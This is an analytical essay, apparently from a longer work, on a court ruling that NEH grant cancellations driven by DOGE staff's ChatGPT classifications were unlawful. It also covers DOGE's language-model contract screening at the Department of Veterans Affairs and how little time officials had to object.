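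On 7 May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the government had unlawfully ended more than 1,400 NEH grants in the first three days of April 2025. She decided the case without a trial, from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record. Without a lawsuit, grant holders would probably never have learned that software played a part.

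### From the staff's ratings to ChatGPT's answers

The NEH normally awards a grant after outside experts, its own staff and a council of private citizens review the application. It had rarely cancelled one. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about twenty years, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and in the examples he remembered the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

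In January 2025 the President ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable", depending on how closely it seemed to relate to these subjects. The ratings did not themselves end any grants.

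Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties and had no experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings on 13 March.

Fox then used ChatGPT on grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and explain why in fewer than 120 characters. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the associations that sued (ACLS, 2026). He did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

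ChatGPT's answer was yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for one about veterans in West Texas, because the series "focuses on veterans". It was also yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for preserving recordings of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT produced reasons because it seemed to have been asked for them. This is speculation, and a simpler explanation may be that the question was broad, since almost any project about people relates in some way to diversity.

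The second review could only add grants to the list. ACLS says that Fox marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI, so passing the ChatGPT test could not remove a grant from the list. Suppose staff and software each wrongly flag 10% of the grants that should pass, and their mistakes are independent. Then 19% of those grants end up on the list if either flag is enough for cancellation, compared with 1% if both are required.

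ChatGPT may have affected the reasons given for the cancellations more than their number. The government cancelled 1,057 grants it had marked as DEI and several hundred others because they dated from the Biden years. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. A grant was therefore likely to be cancelled even if ChatGPT had not classed it as DEI. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate".

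### The acting chairman's objection

McDonald had almost three weeks between the meeting on 12 March and the first cancellation notices on 1 April, but he received the final list only in the last days of that period. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 1,477 entries would have taken him about fifteen working days.

On 31 March Fox asked McDonald for a plan for the final cancellations "by tomorrow AM", and said he and Cavanaugh would carry it out before the end of the week. Fox mentioned "pressure from the top" and asked McDonald to let them know "if you're no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to hurry him.

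Fox asked for a plan and did not offer to spare the grants that McDonald objected to, so this deadline was not an objection window. His message also suggested that the cancellations would go ahead whether or not McDonald took part.

McDonald objected anyway. In an email on 1 April, he wrote that if the reason on the spreadsheet made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it, and "you should allow it to continue". He added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

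McDonald did object, unlike an official who misses a deadline. But he treated the decision as someone else's, even though Congress had given the NEH's chair the power over grants. More time would have helped him find bad entries, but it would have saved those grants only if he had also been willing to refuse.

McDonald also left much of the work to Fox. In the passages that McMahon quotes, McDonald named no individual grants, so Fox would have had to decide which reasons were too weak. When lawyers showed McDonald individual entries in January 2026, he disagreed with several. One covered a project to digitise medical books with liftable flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Others covered a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed during Reconstruction, and a Holocaust education programme at Seton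 Hall University. He could evidently recognise bad reasons when shown them, but the grants had been cancelled nine months earlier.

Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He testified that he did not consider AI appropriate for choosing which grants to end. If he had known, he might have checked more entries or objected more firmly, though his view that the decision belonged to DOGE would still have discouraged him.

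McDonald let DOGE use his name on the notices. DOGE staff wrote them, typed his signature and sent them from an email address outside the agency. A rule requiring the chairman's signature would therefore have achieved little unless he had to sign each notice himself.

The recipients had no chance to object before their grants ended. According to the notices, "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible. On 3 April Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night, with the cancellations effective from the day before. Some scholars said they had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it. One said he had been barred from other major work and had no other income.

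### What the court decided

McMahon held that Fox and Cavanaugh had decided which grants to end, and that no statute gave DOGE the power to do so. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the final decision, as he testified. The judge gave more weight to his email of 1 April. She also noted that he could not explain why some grants were kept when similar ones were ended.

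McDonald may have had some influence over which grants were kept, since ACLS describes the spreadsheet recommending exceptions as his and Wolfson's work. But authority to recommend a few exceptions is much less than authority to decide, which the President's orders had left to agency heads, in consultation with DOGE.

The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". The judge rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had saved after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. The judge wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

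This reasoning would probably also apply if an agency let a program's discriminatory proposals take effect because no official objected. Unlike the European tests of human involvement, it doesn't require a court to decide whether a person took part. But in the NEH case people had actively adopted the answers, so the judge did not have to decide the legal effect of an official's silence.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by ending grants because of the views they seemed to express or their association with the previous administration. She also found that it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as reasons to cancel grants. Fox testified, for example, that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

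The government replied that an elected administration may set its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste, and that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration can lawfully set different priorities for future grants. But she found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit. Congress had also expressly told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

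The ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI to screen grants. The judge also did not decide whether the cancellations violated the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. If an authorised official used ChatGPT to look for grants with overdue financial reports, and did it badly, this ruling would do little to help the recipients.

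The government's strongest argument on appeal would probably be that the case was in the wrong court. The government said that disputes over cancelled grants are contract claims, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court had temporarily blocked lower-court orders about education and health research grants, partly for this reason. McMahon answered that the humanities scholars based their claims on the Constitution and did not ask her to award them money. The justices had been divided in the health research case, so a higher court could reasonably disagree with her.

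The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and inform every recipient of the ruling. She did not order it to pay, so a scholar who won this case might still have to sue elsewhere for the rest of the grant.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

VA staff faced short deadlines before any AI tool was involved. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, reports that early that year DOGE was already choosing VA contracts to cancel. Employees told its reporters that they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, and one recalled having only a few hours.

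An internal email from the same period warned staff that a contract was on a list for possible termination. Anyone who objected had to send a justification up the chain of command. According to the email, justifications for previous requests had been limited to one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or about forty words. The sentence had to show why the contract was "essential" to the health service's legal purposes, so even a useful contract that was good value could fail the test.

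The email did not say what would happen if nobody replied. Staff could reasonably have feared that the contract would end. If so, this procedure would be closer to default-to-execute than anything at the NEH. But the email warned only that DOGE was considering an order to terminate, so someone may still have had to decide whether to issue it.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March and finished the first version of the AI tool the next day. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled contracts that seemed unnecessary "MUNCHABLE", flagging more than 2,000. It therefore cannot have caused the 255-character limit or the deadlines that staff remembered from before Lavingia arrived. ProPublica does not report how long staff had to defend the contracts that the tool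 flagged.

The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had told it to spare "direct patient care", but experts pointed out that doctors and nurses need a great deal of support from others to treat patients. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who has defended agencies' use of machine learning, told ProPublica he doubted that off-the-shelf language models were reliable enough for such a complex task.

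Lavingia says that no contract ended "without human review". He says that he gave the list to VA employees, that other people decided what to cancel, and that staff corrected the wrong values. The VA says that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. These accounts come from the people responsible, and many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. The VA and these employees could both be right, since the people who work with a contract may not see a review by senior staff.

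Reporters identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another for analysing blood samples. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, so officials might have picked some of these without the tool. If only two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts were cancelled, officials would have rejected almost 99% of the tool's suggestions, but the count is incomplete because the VA had not released a list of cancellations.

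The best argument for the tool is the amount of work involved. In February the President gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and Lavingia said nobody could do this by hand. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. At an hour each, reviewing them in 22 working days would have occupied about 430 officials full-time. That is possible for an organisation with nearly 500,000 employees, but few of them are contract experts. Reviewing only the 2,000 flagged contracts would have taken about a dozen people. Screening could have made careful review practical if the tool had chosen contracts sensibly and reviewers had been given an hour for each.

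### The work of defending a grant or contract

At both agencies, someone had to argue for keeping a grant or contract that the government had already agreed to fund. As with the Home Office's immigration tool, disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. The staff who knew the project could best explain what would be lost, but a deadline of a few hours excludes anyone on leave or in a meeting. A forty-word limit also makes it hard to explain what the screening missed. To defend the gene sequencing contract, for example, an employee would have to explain what the device does, why the VA can't maintain it itself and which research would stop.

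These cases are much weaker evidence about ordinary administration. DOGE wanted large cuts within weeks, and Cavanaugh testified that it moved fast so that government employees would not drag their feet. An office that renews café licences has no such reason to hurry its staff. The records also offer no comparison with a similar review in which officials had more time. The details became public through a lawsuit and a leak, which are more likely to expose reviews that went badly. The records therefore can't show how many mistakes officials would catch in a lawful procedure with a fourteen-day objection window.

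The records show that whoever sets the deadline can make it impractical for officials to object, even if they keep the right to. A legislature could guard against this by setting a minimum period for objections and letting staff submit as much evidence as they need. It could also require whoever proposes a cancellation to first read the file and write down what would stop without the money. If they had spent an hour on each grant, Fox and Cavanaugh would have needed more than four months to get through the NEH's list.
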